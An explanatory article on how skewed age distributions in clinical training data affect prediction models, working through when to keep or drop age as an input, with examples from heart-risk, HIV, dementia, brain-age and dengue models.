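# Skewed age distributions in clinical training data, and the choice to keep or drop age in a prediction model

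## Age in clinical data and in prediction models

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Developers train the model by fitting it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Doctors apply it to new patients, who are often older or younger than the people in those records.

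Smoking multiplies coronary risk by less at older ages, so a model trained on younger people can overestimate the risk of older smokers. *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* fitted risk models to 376,177 people and found that, among women aged 40, smokers had heart attacks or died of coronary disease at 5.58 times the rate of non-smokers. At 70 the ratio was 2.05. Suppose a model trained on women of about 40 is applied to a 70-year-old smoker whose ten-year risk would be 5% if she did not smoke. Her actual risk is about 10%, but a model that applies the younger women's ratio would estimate about 25%, and nothing in its output would show that the estimate is wrong.

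### Why age is usually an input

Many clinical models are logistic regressions, which add up a weighted list of inputs and convert the total into a probability. An invented example:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −7 + 0.08 × age + 0.7 × smoker

Here p is the predicted probability, and "smoker" is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers. For a non-smoker, the formula gives 4.7% at age 50 and 35% at age 80. If the developers had data only on patients aged 40 to 69, the formula would still give a probability for someone aged 20 or 95. Predicting for ages outside the range in the training data is called extrapolation. Neural networks use a far more complicated calculation than this sum, but they also return a number for any age.

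Most clinical models include the patient's age as an input, called the age feature. In an abstract collected in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Johanna Damen and her co-workers counted 363 models that predict heart and circulatory disease in the general population. Of these, 321 (88%) used age, slightly fewer than used smoking. *Cardiovascular risk–prediction models in cancer survivors* lists age in 26 of 27 scores. Of 71 models for the course of COVID-19 in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, 48 used age, more than twice as many as used any other predictor.

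Prediction models use age mostly for practical reasons. Almost every medical record contains it, it costs nothing to measure, and the rates of most diseases climb steeply in later life. Age is also hard to improve on as a predictor. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model similar to the language models behind chatbots, which predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses and habits. In simulations of people's health from age 60 onwards, Delphi-2M got about 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and under 14% twenty years later. Predictions from age and sex alone got 12 to 13% right.

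### How datasets become skewed by age

The age distribution of a dataset is the number of patients it contains at each age. For prediction, the distribution is skewed when its ages cluster in a range that does not match the patients the model will serve. Statisticians use "skewness" more narrowly, to mean asymmetry, so a dataset of people in their fifties can have a symmetrical age distribution and still be skewed for a model used in a children's hospital.

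Clinical trials are one source of skew, because their organisers set age limits. Marcisz-Grzanka, Kłosowska and colleagues (2025), in *Eligibility criteria in phase 3 randomized controlled trials in gastric cancer*, examined 207 late-stage trials of treatments for stomach cancer, which mostly affects people over 60. Of these trials, 99 (47.8%) had an upper age limit, most often 75, and such limits became more common between 2009 and 2024. Upper age limits are also common in dementia trials. *Analysis of eligibility criteria in Alzheimer's and related dementias clinical trials* reports that 101 of 171 US-funded trials with an age requirement had a maximum age, with a median of 80.

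Age limits are only part of how trials select participants. Holder, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease*, applied the entry rules of 14 aspirin trials to the records of 570,211 people in England aged 40 and over. The median share excluded was 90.7%, and it was still 81.3% among people who met a trial's age and sex rules. A model built on trial data may therefore predict poorly even for patients within the trial's age range, because they differ from its participants in other ways.

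Volunteer cohorts usually recruit within a fixed age window. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69, and 503,317 of them (5.45%) joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that uptake was 9% among people aged 60 and over but 3% among those aged 40 to 44, so the cohort skews older even within its age window. Participants were also healthier than the general population, with death rates at ages 70 to 74 that were 46.2% lower for men and 55.5% lower for women.

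Fry and colleagues argue that links between an exposure and a disease may still hold for the wider public. That is plausible for a ratio, such as the effect of smoking, but much less safe for a predicted probability, which depends on how common the disease is. Delphi-2M, for example, makes predictions across the whole of life, but it was trained on 402,799 UK Biobank participants, and all its training data on childhood illness come from people who survived to at least 40 and then volunteered. Shmatko and colleagues also tested it on 1.93 million Danes without refitting it, which is a stricter check than most models get.

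Hospital records skew towards older patients because older people fall ill more often. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* describes a widely used American database in which the mean age was 58.8 across all hospital admissions and 64.7 across intensive care stays. Children tend to be missing because they generally cannot give legal consent to research, so a parent or guardian has to, and ethics committees ask for extra justification. Many researchers therefore set the minimum age at 18, and medical imaging collections in particular contain few children.

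Clinical data may lack exact ages over 89 because of US privacy law. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a section of the US health privacy rule published in the eCFR, allows a hospital to treat records as anonymous once it removes a list of identifiers. The list includes every age over 89, which the hospital must either remove or merge into "a single category of age 90 or older". The hospital can keep exact ages if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. It can also keep them in a "limited data set" shared under a signed agreement, since the removals required for that do not include age.

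*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) codes every patient over 89 as 91, so a model cannot distinguish a patient of 90 from one of 102. The database also no longer includes newborns. The lost detail about the oldest patients matters more each decade. In *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data*, Moffatt and Leshin note that the share of Americans aged 90 or over was more than two and a half times as large in 2010 as in 1980, and they suggest that the age threshold could rise.

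### Discrimination, calibration and base rate

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

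Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If 40 do, the predicted risk is half the real risk. Calibration can change while the AUROC stays the same. Halving every score in the AUROC example doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but each patient's predicted risk is now half what it was.

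The base rate of a disease is the share of a group that has it. If 30 of every 1,000 people aged 40 and 150 of every 1,000 people aged 75 have the disease, the base rate is 3% at age 40 and 15% at age 75.

### What can change between training and use

A model with an age feature estimates P(Y = 1 | x, a), the probability of disease (Y = 1) among people of age a with measurements x. It is correctly specified if some choice of its coefficients would match that probability exactly, and misspecified otherwise.

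The mildest change is in the mix of ages. More 75-year-old patients arrive and fewer 40-year-olds, but a person of a given age with given measurements is as likely to be ill as before. This is a form of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays fixed (*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A correctly specified and well-fitted model still gives the right risk for each kind of patient, because only their proportions have changed. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated in this situation, provided the new patients fall within the range of the training data.

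A model's AUROC can differ between populations even if every probability it gives is correct. A model that relies on age will rank people well in a group aged 20 to 90 and less well among people aged 60 to 69, who barely differ in age. A lower AUROC within an age band therefore need not mean worse predictions, which complicates subgroup audits that measure performance separately for each band.

Being correctly specified does not remove the need for data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a broad set of correctly specified models, no method beats ordinary fitting to the old patients by more than a constant factor. They also show that the error grows with the distance between old and new patients. For a straight-line model with age as its only input, their bound is proportional to

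1 + E[(a − m)²] / s²

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of age in training, and the average E runs over the new patients. With no shift this equals 2. The men in the WHO data had a mean age of 54 and a standard deviation of 9. Serving men with a mean age of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 raises it to about 9.7, so the developers would need nearly five times as many training patients to achieve the same bound. And that is the good case, in which the straight line really does continue to 80.

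A misspecified model has no such protection, and a change in the age mix alone can make its predictions less accurate. For example, a model might use a single smoking ratio for women of all ages, when the true ratio runs from 5.58 down to 2.05. The fitted ratio is then a compromise that depends mostly on the most common ages in the training data. It will not suit a group with a different age mix, even if the effect of smoking at each age is the same. Ge and colleagues show that ordinary fitting is no longer the best choice for a misspecified model. In some settings the best choice is a weighted version, which weights each training patient by how common such patients are in the new group relative to the training group.

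However, weighting can only increase the influence of patients who are in the data, so it cannot help if there are no children. Ge and colleagues suggest that today's very large models are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified. This helps within the training range, but outside it flexibility is if anything a drawback, because many different curves fit the same adults equally well and give different predictions for children.

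Whether a change in the base rate harms a model depends on its cause. Suppose a clinic's patients shift from 80% aged 40 and 20% aged 75 to the reverse. With the base rates above, the clinic's overall rate rises from 5.4% to 12.6%, but a model that uses age already accounts for the rise.

Suppose instead that the disease becomes more common among people of the same age, while sick people's test results do not change. Take a test that detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. A positive result means a 20% chance of disease at a base rate of 3%, and a 59% chance at a base rate of 15%. The test still separates sick from healthy people equally well, so its AUROC does not change, but a model that learned to predict 20% after a positive result is now badly calibrated. Multiplying the predicted odds of disease by the same factor (5.7 here) corrects every prediction.

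van Amsterdam ties this pattern to diagnosis, where the disease causes the measurements, and the opposite pattern to prognosis, where present characteristics cause the future outcome. In 1,170 retests of 342 heart-disease models, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This is the direction he predicted, but only 16 of those retests involved diagnostic models. Age also muddies the division, as he acknowledges, because it is a cause of many diseases and yet sits in diagnostic models beside their symptoms.

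What is sure to break even a correctly specified model is a change in the relation between measurements and disease at a given age. Say a hospital replaces its laboratory analyser, and the new machine reads 20% higher on the same blood. A reading that used to signal danger in a patient of 60 now signals less of it. The model still returns the old probability, the true one is different, and wherever the two differ the model is wrong. More patients from the old analyser would only pin down the old probability more precisely. (A higher base rate among people of the same age is strictly a mild case of this, one that a single correction can fix.)

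### Three meanings of "dropping age"

People use "dropping age" to mean leaving age out of a model's inputs, deleting it from the dataset, or restricting the model to certain ages.

Leaving age out of the inputs means that the model predicts from the other measurements alone. What it then learns is an average over the ages in the training data:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(a | x)

The last term is the age mix among people with measurements x. In the clinic whose patients grew older, if the measurements carry no information about age or disease, a model without age predicts a 5.4% risk for everyone. After the shift, the average risk is 12.6%, so the model understates it by more than half. A model with age still correctly predicts 3% for younger patients and 15% for older ones. The change in age mix is harmless to that model, but when age is omitted, it changes the relation between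 the inputs and disease.

The argument for dropping age from a model is that the training data may be flawed. If the sick patients came from an adult ward and the healthy ones from a children's clinic, age would predict the label almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to the disease. A model that uses this kind of pattern, called a shortcut, will fail elsewhere. Dropping age may not remove the shortcut, because the model may still be able to partly infer age from proxies such as a blood test or an X-ray. Anti-discrimination law may also affect whether a model can use age.

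Deleting age from the dataset goes further than leaving it out of the model, because nobody can then audit the model by age group or compute weights to correct a skewed age mix. Missing or coarse age data causes some of the same problems. *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning* (Chu et al., 2024) found only eight studies that had tried to reduce bias against older people, six of them using images of faces. Exact age breakdowns were not readily available for seven of the datasets, and others grouped together everyone over 55 or 60, which hides any difference between a patient of 62 and one of 88. A developer who wants a model without age can leave it out of the inputs and still keep it in the dataset.

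Restricting the model to certain ages leaves its inputs and data unchanged. SCORE2, a European heart-risk score described in *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions*, is for people aged 40 to 69. Holder and colleagues likewise calculated QRISK3, a British score, only for patients under 85. Of the three options, only this one prevents extrapolation, but patients outside the limits get no prediction unless someone builds a model for them.

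## A study of young adults: calculating whether to keep or drop age

Developers sometimes leave age out of a model's inputs because their training patients were all about the same age. Age explains little within such a group, but it may explain more among later patients. An invented example shows how to calculate whether keeping or dropping age gives the smaller error.

Suppose an outcome, such as a laboratory value, rises by an average of 0.5 units per year of age (the slope, b). Among people of the same age, the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 units (s_e, the residual spread). The developers train on n patients whose mean age m is 25 and whose ages have a standard deviation s of 3 years, so nearly all of them are between 19 and 31. A doctor then applies the model to a patient of 70. To keep the algebra short, age is the only possible input for now, and the outcome is a number instead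 of a probability.

### How precisely a narrow study measures the effect of age

Least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight line, estimates the slope as

b̂ = Σ(xᵢ − m)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − m)²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the age and outcome of patient i, and ȳ is the mean outcome. Each patient's outcome is the average for that age plus a random departure eᵢ, so the formula becomes

b̂ = b + Σ(xᵢ − m)eᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − m)²

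The second term is the error in the estimated slope. It averages zero over many repetitions of the study, and its variance is s_e² / Σ(xᵢ − m)². The sum of squared age differences equals n s², so the typical size of the error, the standard error, is

s_e / (s√n)

With 400 patients, the standard error of the slope is 10 / (3 × 20), or 0.17, a third of the true slope. With 25 patients it is 0.67, which is larger than the true slope. If the 400 patients' ages had a standard deviation of 15 years instead of 3, it would be 0.033. To match that precision with young adults alone, the developers would need 10,000 patients.

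### Predicting for a 70-year-old

With age kept, the prediction for a patient of age x is ȳ + b̂(x − m). Its error has two parts, which are uncorrelated: the error in the mean outcome and the error in the slope, multiplied by the patient's distance from the mean age. The expected squared error, measured against the true average for people of age x, is

kept: s_e²/n + s_e²(x − m)²/(n s²)

With age dropped, everyone gets the prediction ȳ. There is no slope to estimate, but the model misses the whole effect of age:

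dropped: s_e²/n + b²(x − m)²

Subtracting one from the other leaves

dropped − kept = (x − m)² × [b² − s_e²/(n s²)]

Keeping age therefore gives the smaller expected error exactly when |b| exceeds s_e/(s√n), the standard error of the slope. Except at exactly 25, where the two choices tie, the patient's age affects how much the expected errors differ but not which is smaller, so whichever choice is better at 28 is also better at 70.

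The 70-year-old patient is 45 years above the mean age. Dropping age makes the prediction 22.5 units too low. If the model keeps age and is trained on 400 patients, the error in the slope typically shifts the prediction by 45 × 0.17, or about 7.5 units, so age should stay. With 25 training patients the typical shift is 30 units, and dropping age is better, though both predictions are poor. The two errors are equal at about 45 training patients.

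A test on more young adults would barely show the difference between the models with and without age. Each new patient's own departure from the average adds 100 to the expected squared error of either model. With 400 training patients, the expected squared error for a new patient from the same young group is 100.5 with age and 102.5 without it. For a 70-year-old, it is 156.5 with age and 606.5 without it.

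### If the line bends

The algebra assumes that the straight line continues from the twenties to 70, which can't be checked with patients aged 19 to 31. Suppose the outcome rises by 0.5 units a year until 40 and then stops rising. The true difference between ages 25 and 70 is 7.5 units. A well-estimated line predicts 22.5, which is 15 too high, while the model without age predicts no difference, which is 7.5 too low. If the rise instead doubles to 1 unit a year after 40, the true difference is 37.5 units. The line is then 15 too low and the model without age 37.5 too low.

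However, keeping age can be better even if the line isn't exactly right. With 400 patients, the model with age has the smaller expected error at age 70 whenever the true difference exceeds 12.5 units, a little over half of what the line predicts. The model without age also extrapolates, using a flat line.

How well a straight line fits the rise in heart disease risk with age depends on the scale. *Can cardiovascular disease guidelines that advise treatment decisions based on absolute risk*, a discussion of American treatment rules, gives the ten-year risk from age alone as 3% at 50, 7.5% at 60 and at least 15% at 70. A straight line through the first two risks reaches only 12% at 70. A straight line through the same two points in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, reaches 17.5%, which is consistent with at least 15%.

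The effect of diabetes, like that of smoking, shrinks with age. In *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, diabetes multiplied the rate of heart attacks and coronary deaths by 4.65 among women of 40 and by 2.31 among women of 70, so a model with the right age slope can still predict poorly for older women. Extrapolation fails in practice as well as in invented examples, as it did when dengue models trained on children were tested on adults.

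### What the other inputs absorb

Most models have other inputs, and some of them rise or fall with age. When developers drop age, these inputs take over part of its effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose the model also uses blood pressure. Each extra point adds c = 0.2 units to the outcome among people of the same age, and blood pressure itself rises by 1 point per year of age. Once age is gone, the coefficient that least squares gives to blood pressure is no longer c but

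c + b × d

where d is the slope from a regression of age on blood pressure, in years per point. It equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of blood pressure. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points among the young adults, d is 9/100, or 0.09, and the coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.245. For a 70-year-old whose blood pressure is 45 points above the training average, the extra 0.045 supplies about 2 of the missing 22.5 units.

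If the standard deviation of the training ages increases to 15 years and everything else stays the same, blood pressure predicts age much better, d rises to 0.71, and the coefficient becomes 0.56. On average, the model then recovers 71% of the missing age effect, compared with 9% in the narrow study. This is why leaving age out can look harmless in a dataset with a wide range of ages.

The recovered part doesn't always transfer to new patients. If most 70-year-olds at a new hospital take drugs that lower their blood pressure, the model will treat them as younger than they are. If a patient of average age has blood pressure 20 points high because of kidney disease, the model will add 7 units as though the patient were older.

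The keep-or-drop rule still holds when the model has other inputs, with one change. Only the part of age that the other inputs cannot predict helps to measure the slope, so s becomes s√(1 − r²), where r² is the share of the variation in age that the other inputs explain. In the young group r² is 0.09, and the standard error rises only from 0.167 to 0.175. In other datasets r² can be large. In *Prediction of chronological and biological age from laboratory data*, a model given 356 laboratory measurements from 67,563 Americans aged 1 to 85 estimated their ages to within 4.8 years on average. COVID-19, Parkinson's and sedation models have also picked up information about age without having it as an input.

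### Published models without age

Four dementia risk scores, CogDrisk, ANU-ADRI, CAIDE and LIBRA, add up points for risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure. Huque and Anstey (2025), in *Assessment of dementia risk scores in predicting mild cognitive impairment*, tested them on three cohorts, then recalculated them without age, sex and education. They said they did this because most participants were in midlife, from 40 to 64, and three of the scores give no points for age or sex in that range. They also wanted a fair comparison with LIBRA, which doesn't use age, sex or education.

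Removing age could reduce the performance of those three scores only slightly, since nearly everyone had the same number of age points. Even the full versions of all the scores were weak, with overall AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.59. CAIDE, which includes points for age in midlife, had the highest AUROC in the American cohort, at 0.57 compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for the others. It differs from them in other ways too, so age may not be the reason.

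"Midlife" also covers cohorts of very different usefulness for measuring an age effect. The Australian participants had ages with a standard deviation of only 1.5 years. The 5,778 Americans had one of about 5 years, which makes s√n about 380, compared with 60 in the invented study of 400 young adults. By the rule above, the American cohort could have supported an age effect of its own. (The rule is for numerical outcomes, but s√n matters in much the same way for a yes-or-no outcome.)

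HIV risk scores for women in southern and eastern Africa allow a more direct comparison of wide and narrow age ranges. Clinics can use these scores to decide whom to offer drugs that prevent infection. *Risk scores for predicting HIV incidence among adult heterosexual populations* (Jia, Eilerts and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how developers chose the inputs. Developers kept age in three of the four scores built on data from women of all ages and in none of the three built on data from young women only.

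In *Age-Specific Risk Scores Do Not Improve HIV-1 Prediction Among Women*, Peebles, Palanee-Phillips and colleagues (2020) used data on 5,573 South African women from a contraceptive trial. They screened 25 candidate inputs and built separate scores for ages 18 to 24 and 25 to 35. Only the older women's score included age, because women under 27 in that group caught HIV at 2.12 times the rate of the rest.

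Yet age mattered across the two groups, since 5.4 per 100 of the younger women became infected per year, compared with 3.4 per 100 of the older women. A developer with data only on women aged 18 to 24 would not have seen this difference. The age-specific scores reached AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 in internal validation, compared with 0.61 for VOICE, an earlier score that included age, applied to all the women. Leaving age out of the younger women's score therefore did no visible harm among women of that age, but the comparison could not show how that score would perform in older women.

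Castor, Burgess and colleagues (2022), in *Age-Restriction of a Validated Risk Scoring Tool Better Predicts HIV Acquisition*, kept the VOICE score but restricted it to women under 25. VOICE gives points for being under 25, so after the restriction everyone got the same age points. The AUROC was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.74) among women of all ages and 0.69 (0.60 to 0.78) among those under 25. The sample had only 444 women and 60 infections, and the intervals overlap so much that the rise could easily be due to chance. In the full sample, women under 25 had 2.47 times the infection rate of older women, a difference the restricted score cannot represent.

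An age item that gives everyone the same points can still do harm if the score has a fixed cut-off. Giovenco, Pettifor and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing risk for HIV infection among adolescent girls in South Africa*, applied the VOICE risk score to 2,178 schoolgirls aged 13 to 20. Every girl received the 2 points for being under 25. A cut-off of 5 points, which had selected 64% of the women in the original trial, selected 94% of the girls. Without the age points, the same cut-off would have selected about 8% of the girls but identified only 5 of the 33 infections.

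The age points were also misleading. They came from a trial of women aged 18 to 45, in which younger women had a higher risk, but three-quarters of the schoolgirls had never had sex and only 1.34 per 100 became infected per year. The score's AUROC was 0.55 among the schoolgirls, down from 0.71 in the original trial. Asking only whether a girl was sexually active gave an AUROC of 0.65.

Sometimes developers have no choice but to drop age. A depression score described in *Exploring the role of immune pathways* came from a Brazilian birth cohort surveyed at age 15, so s was zero and the age slope could not be estimated. The score predicted depression at 18 with an AUROC of 0.78. Xu, MacSweeney and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing a prediction model for depression risk using an early adolescent sample*, then tested its weights on 9,854 American children aged 9 to 11.

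### The same model, tested on different ages

Like the AUROC, other measures of accuracy depend partly on the ages of the people in the test. Brain-age models, which take a brain scan and output an estimate of the person's age, show this. de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, trained one on UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 82 and tested it on groups of equal size, each excluding more of the younger people than the last. The mean predicted ages and typical errors (root mean square) below are calculated from the averages and spreads they report.

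| Ages in the test group | Mean age | Mean predicted age | Typical error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–82 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 5.28 |
| 50–82 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 5.15 |
| 55–82 | 66.2 | 64.2 | 5.14 |
| 60–82 | 68.2 | 64.2 | 6.00 |
| 65–82 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 7.75 |

The model is the same in every row. The error falls slightly at first, because a narrower age group leaves less room for large errors, then grows as the test group moves away from the average age in the training data. The correlation between predicted and true age drops throughout. R², the share of the variation in age that the predictions explain, is about 0.5 for the full age range. It is below zero for ages 65 to 82, where predicting the group's mean age for everyone would be more accurate.

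The averages in the third column barely moved, which is odd because a model that can tell older brains from younger ones should give a higher average in an older group. The way the scans were prepared may be the cause. de Lange and colleagues subtracted the median from each brain measurement before each run, and if the median came from the test group itself, this step would have removed the signs that the whole group was older. That would not explain the fall in correlation, but it may explain part of the growth in error.

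Different studies are even harder to compare. De Lange and colleagues also built a model on 622 people aged 18 to 87 from another cohort, Cam-CAN. It looks better than a UK Biobank model trained on tens of thousands of people when judged by correlation (0.87 against 0.73), but worse when judged by typical error (9.1 years against 5.2).

A common correction makes the problem worse. Researchers fit a line to the relation between predicted and true age, then use each person's true age to remove the leftover trend. The correction raised the correlation between predicted and true age in UK Biobank from 0.73 to 0.90, but it also improved the scores of models whose data the team had deliberately scrambled.

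Two papers on brain age reduce these problems in how they report results. *A Two-Stage Multi-Modal MRI Framework for Lifespan Brain Age Prediction* (2026) gives the error separately for six stages of life. *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (2026) adds a rank correlation, which measures how well the model orders people by age, even if its estimates are all too high or too low. A developer choosing between models with and without age can compare them most safely on the same patients, including some at ages for which the model will be used.

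### Variance filters and significance tests

Automatic steps often remove age without the developer deciding to drop it. One such step, the variance filter, deletes any input whose variance falls below a threshold. *MaSS-Droid*, a 2025 paper on detecting malicious phone software, calls this filter a standard step in fields including bioinformatics. Whether it deletes age depends on the units. In the young group, age has a variance of 9 when measured in years and 0.09 when measured in decades, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep age in years but delete age in decades.

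More importantly, the filter does not use the outcome, as *An integrative machine learning framework for classifying SEER breast cancer* acknowledges. That study removed only inputs with no variation, which does no harm within the dataset. *Risk prediction model for overall survival in lung cancer* tested its inputs for near-zero variance and made the opposite mistake, taking the even distribution of age as a sign that age was relevant to survival. An input's spread (s in the formula) affects how precisely a study can measure the input's effect (b), but it gives no information about the effect itself.

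The other habit is to drop inputs that are not statistically significant. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce an estimate this large if the true effect were zero. For 14 of the 34 muscle-loss models in *Prediction models for sarcopenia in older adults in China*, inputs were chosen by testing each one separately and then testing those that passed together. In *The challenges for developing prognostic prediction models for acute kidney injury*, a review of kidney injury in hospitalised children, one-at-a-time testing was used for 13 of 16 models.

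In the invented example, suppose the developers have 100 young adults. The standard error is 0.33, so if they keep age, error in the slope typically adds 15 units of error at age 70, clearly less than the 22.5 units from dropping age. But a test at the usual 5% level requires an estimated slope of about 0.66 or more, which a study of this size produces only about one time in three. Developers who rely on the test would therefore usually drop an input that would have helped. When age passes the test, its estimated effect is at least a third too large.

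The keep-or-drop rule gives a more suitable threshold. Keeping age helps when the true slope is larger than its standard error. Because estimates are noisy, the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error is on average 1 higher than the true squared ratio. Age should therefore be kept when its estimated slope is at least about 1.4 (the square root of 2) times its standard error, compared with about 2 for the 5% test. Akaike's information criterion, a common way of choosing between models, uses the 1.4 threshold for a single extra input. Peebles and colleagues used this criterion for their final choice, but their first screening, at the 10% level, had already required about 1.6.

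Finding no age effect in a small, young sample is weak evidence that age doesn't matter. *Examining factors related to low performance of predicting remission* studied recovery from depression in fewer than 100 patients, half of them aged 18 to 25. Age was not among its leading predictors, although other studies had found it important, and the paper suggests this may be because the sample was young.

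### Borrowing an age effect, or limiting the ages

Developers whose own data say little about age can take the slope from somebody else's. They fix the age contribution in advance, for example at 0.5 units per year, and fit only the other coefficients to their own patients. If the borrowed slope is b₀, the expected squared error at age x is

s_e²/n + (b₀ − b)²(x − m)²

A model with a borrowed age slope, b₀, predicts better than one without age whenever b₀ is closer to the true slope than zero is. If the true slope is 0.5, any b₀ between 0 and 1 meets this condition. The borrowed slope also predicts better than the developers' own estimate if its error is smaller than that estimate's standard error. In an outside study of 400 people with an age spread of 15 years, the typical error in the slope would shift predictions at age 70 by 1.5 units, compared with 7.5 units for the 400 young adults.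 If the developers combined the two estimates in proportion to their precision, the outside estimate would get 25 times the weight of their own.

The outside slope has to come from a model with the same other inputs as the prediction model. Suppose the outside study did not measure blood pressure. Its age slope would include the effect of ageing that works through blood pressure, and would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. Putting 0.7 into a model that already has a blood-pressure term counts that effect twice, which adds 9 units to the prediction for a typical 70-year-old. The outside population may also differ in other ways, so a slope from another country or decade could be badly off.

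Dementia researchers already borrow risk estimates from other studies on a large scale. CogDrisk, as Huque and Anstey describe it, converts risk ratios from systematic reviews into points for each of its 17 factors, including age. Outside data can also correct the overall level of risk that a model predicts. *Development of an Australian cardiovascular disease mortality risk score* pooled Australian cohorts and then adjusted the five-year score to national statistics.

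Researchers can also state the ages for which the model is valid. *Development and web-based implementation of a machine learning model*, a 2026 study that predicts outcomes in the year after a stroke, trained its model on patients aged 60 and over and cautions that its performance in younger patients is unknown. Another option is to build a separate model for each age band, as *Age Specific Models to Capture the Change in Risk Factor Contribution* did for strokes. Its separate models ranked people by risk more accurately and were better calibrated under 60, but made little difference above that age. Each model is trained on only a narrow range of ages, so most of the age effect has to come from differences in the base rate between bands.

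Many models set no maximum age, including most (seven) of the heart-risk models for older people in *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults*. It is unclear whether the training data for those seven included enough very old people. Where developers do set a limit, doctors may still use the model for patients above it. According to *Cardiovascular risk prediction in women*, SCORE, a European heart-risk model for people aged 40 to 65, overestimated deaths at ages 65 to 69 and underestimated them at 70 to 79. Because the error changed direction, no single correction factor could have fixed it for both age groups.

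## Dengue models trained on children and tested on adults

Dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, is hard to tell from other fevers in its first days, and laboratory confirmation can be slow or expensive. Researchers have therefore built models that estimate a patient's probability of dengue from symptoms and routine blood counts. Some of these models were trained only on children, although adults catch dengue too.

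In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) measured how well such models transfer between places and age groups. They fitted a logistic regression to each of five public datasets and applied each model to the other four. Every model used age, white blood cell count and platelet count. Platelets are cell fragments that help blood to clot, and both counts tend to fall in dengue. The AUROCs below are for held-out patients from the dataset each model was fitted to.

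| Country | Patients | Ages | Share with dengue | AUROC within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 5,726 | 1–15 | 29.7% | 0.83 |
| Thailand | 257 | 6 months–15 | 60.7% | 0.82 and 0.86 |
| Indonesia | 1,486 | 1–98 | 31.4% | 0.89 |
| Philippines | 1,573 | 1–85 | 16.3% | 0.85 |
| Malaysia | 368 | 18–78 | 45.4% | 0.74 |

The Thai dataset has two AUROCs because it contains blood counts from different days of each child's illness. Park, Srikiatkhachorn and colleagues (2018), in *Use of structural equation models to predict dengue illness phenotype*, numbered the days backwards from the end of the fever. Lu and colleagues mistakenly describe them as days before the fever began. They fitted one model to the counts from three days before the fever ended and another to the counts from one day before it ended. That makes 28 pairings of a training set with a test set from another country.

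Across these pairings the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.894, and both extremes came from tests on the Indonesian patients. A model trained on the Philippine data scored 0.894, so the Indonesian patients were not unusually hard to diagnose. A model trained on Thai children scored 0.547, little better than guessing. Gasem, Kosasih and colleagues (2020) reported in *An observational prospective cohort study of the epidemiology of hospitalized patients* that 58.1% of the Indonesian patients were over 18. Models trained on Vietnamese or Thai children also did much worse on the Philippine patients.

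Models trained on the Indonesian or Philippine data, which cover nearly all ages, did not have this problem when tested on the Vietnamese and Thai children. Their AUROCs were above 0.75.

### How a children's age slope misranks adults

Tuan, Nhan and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of a Novel Classifier for the Early Diagnosis*, published the formula they fitted to the Vietnamese children:

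log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.236 + 0.139 × age − 0.254 × white cells − 0.006 × platelets

Here p is the probability of dengue, and both counts are in thousands per cubic millimetre. Children with dengue had a median age of 9 years, a median white cell count of 4.74 and a median platelet count of 180. For children without dengue, the medians were 5 years, 8.90 and 242. The table applies the formula to a child with each set of median values, then to two invented adults with the same blood counts.

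| Patient | Age | Contribution of age | Contribution of blood counts | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with dengue | 9 | +1.25 | −2.28 | 55% |
| Child without dengue | 5 | +0.70 | −3.71 | 14% |
| Adult with dengue | 20 | +2.78 | −2.28 | 85% |
| Adult without dengue | 45 | +6.26 | −3.71 | 98% |

The formula ranks the children correctly but the adults wrongly. The difference in blood counts contributes 1.43 to the log-odds and each year of age adds 0.139, so a patient without dengue who is more than about ten years older than a patient with dengue will typically get the higher score. Age gaps that large are rare among children aged 1 to 15 but common among patients aged 1 to 98.

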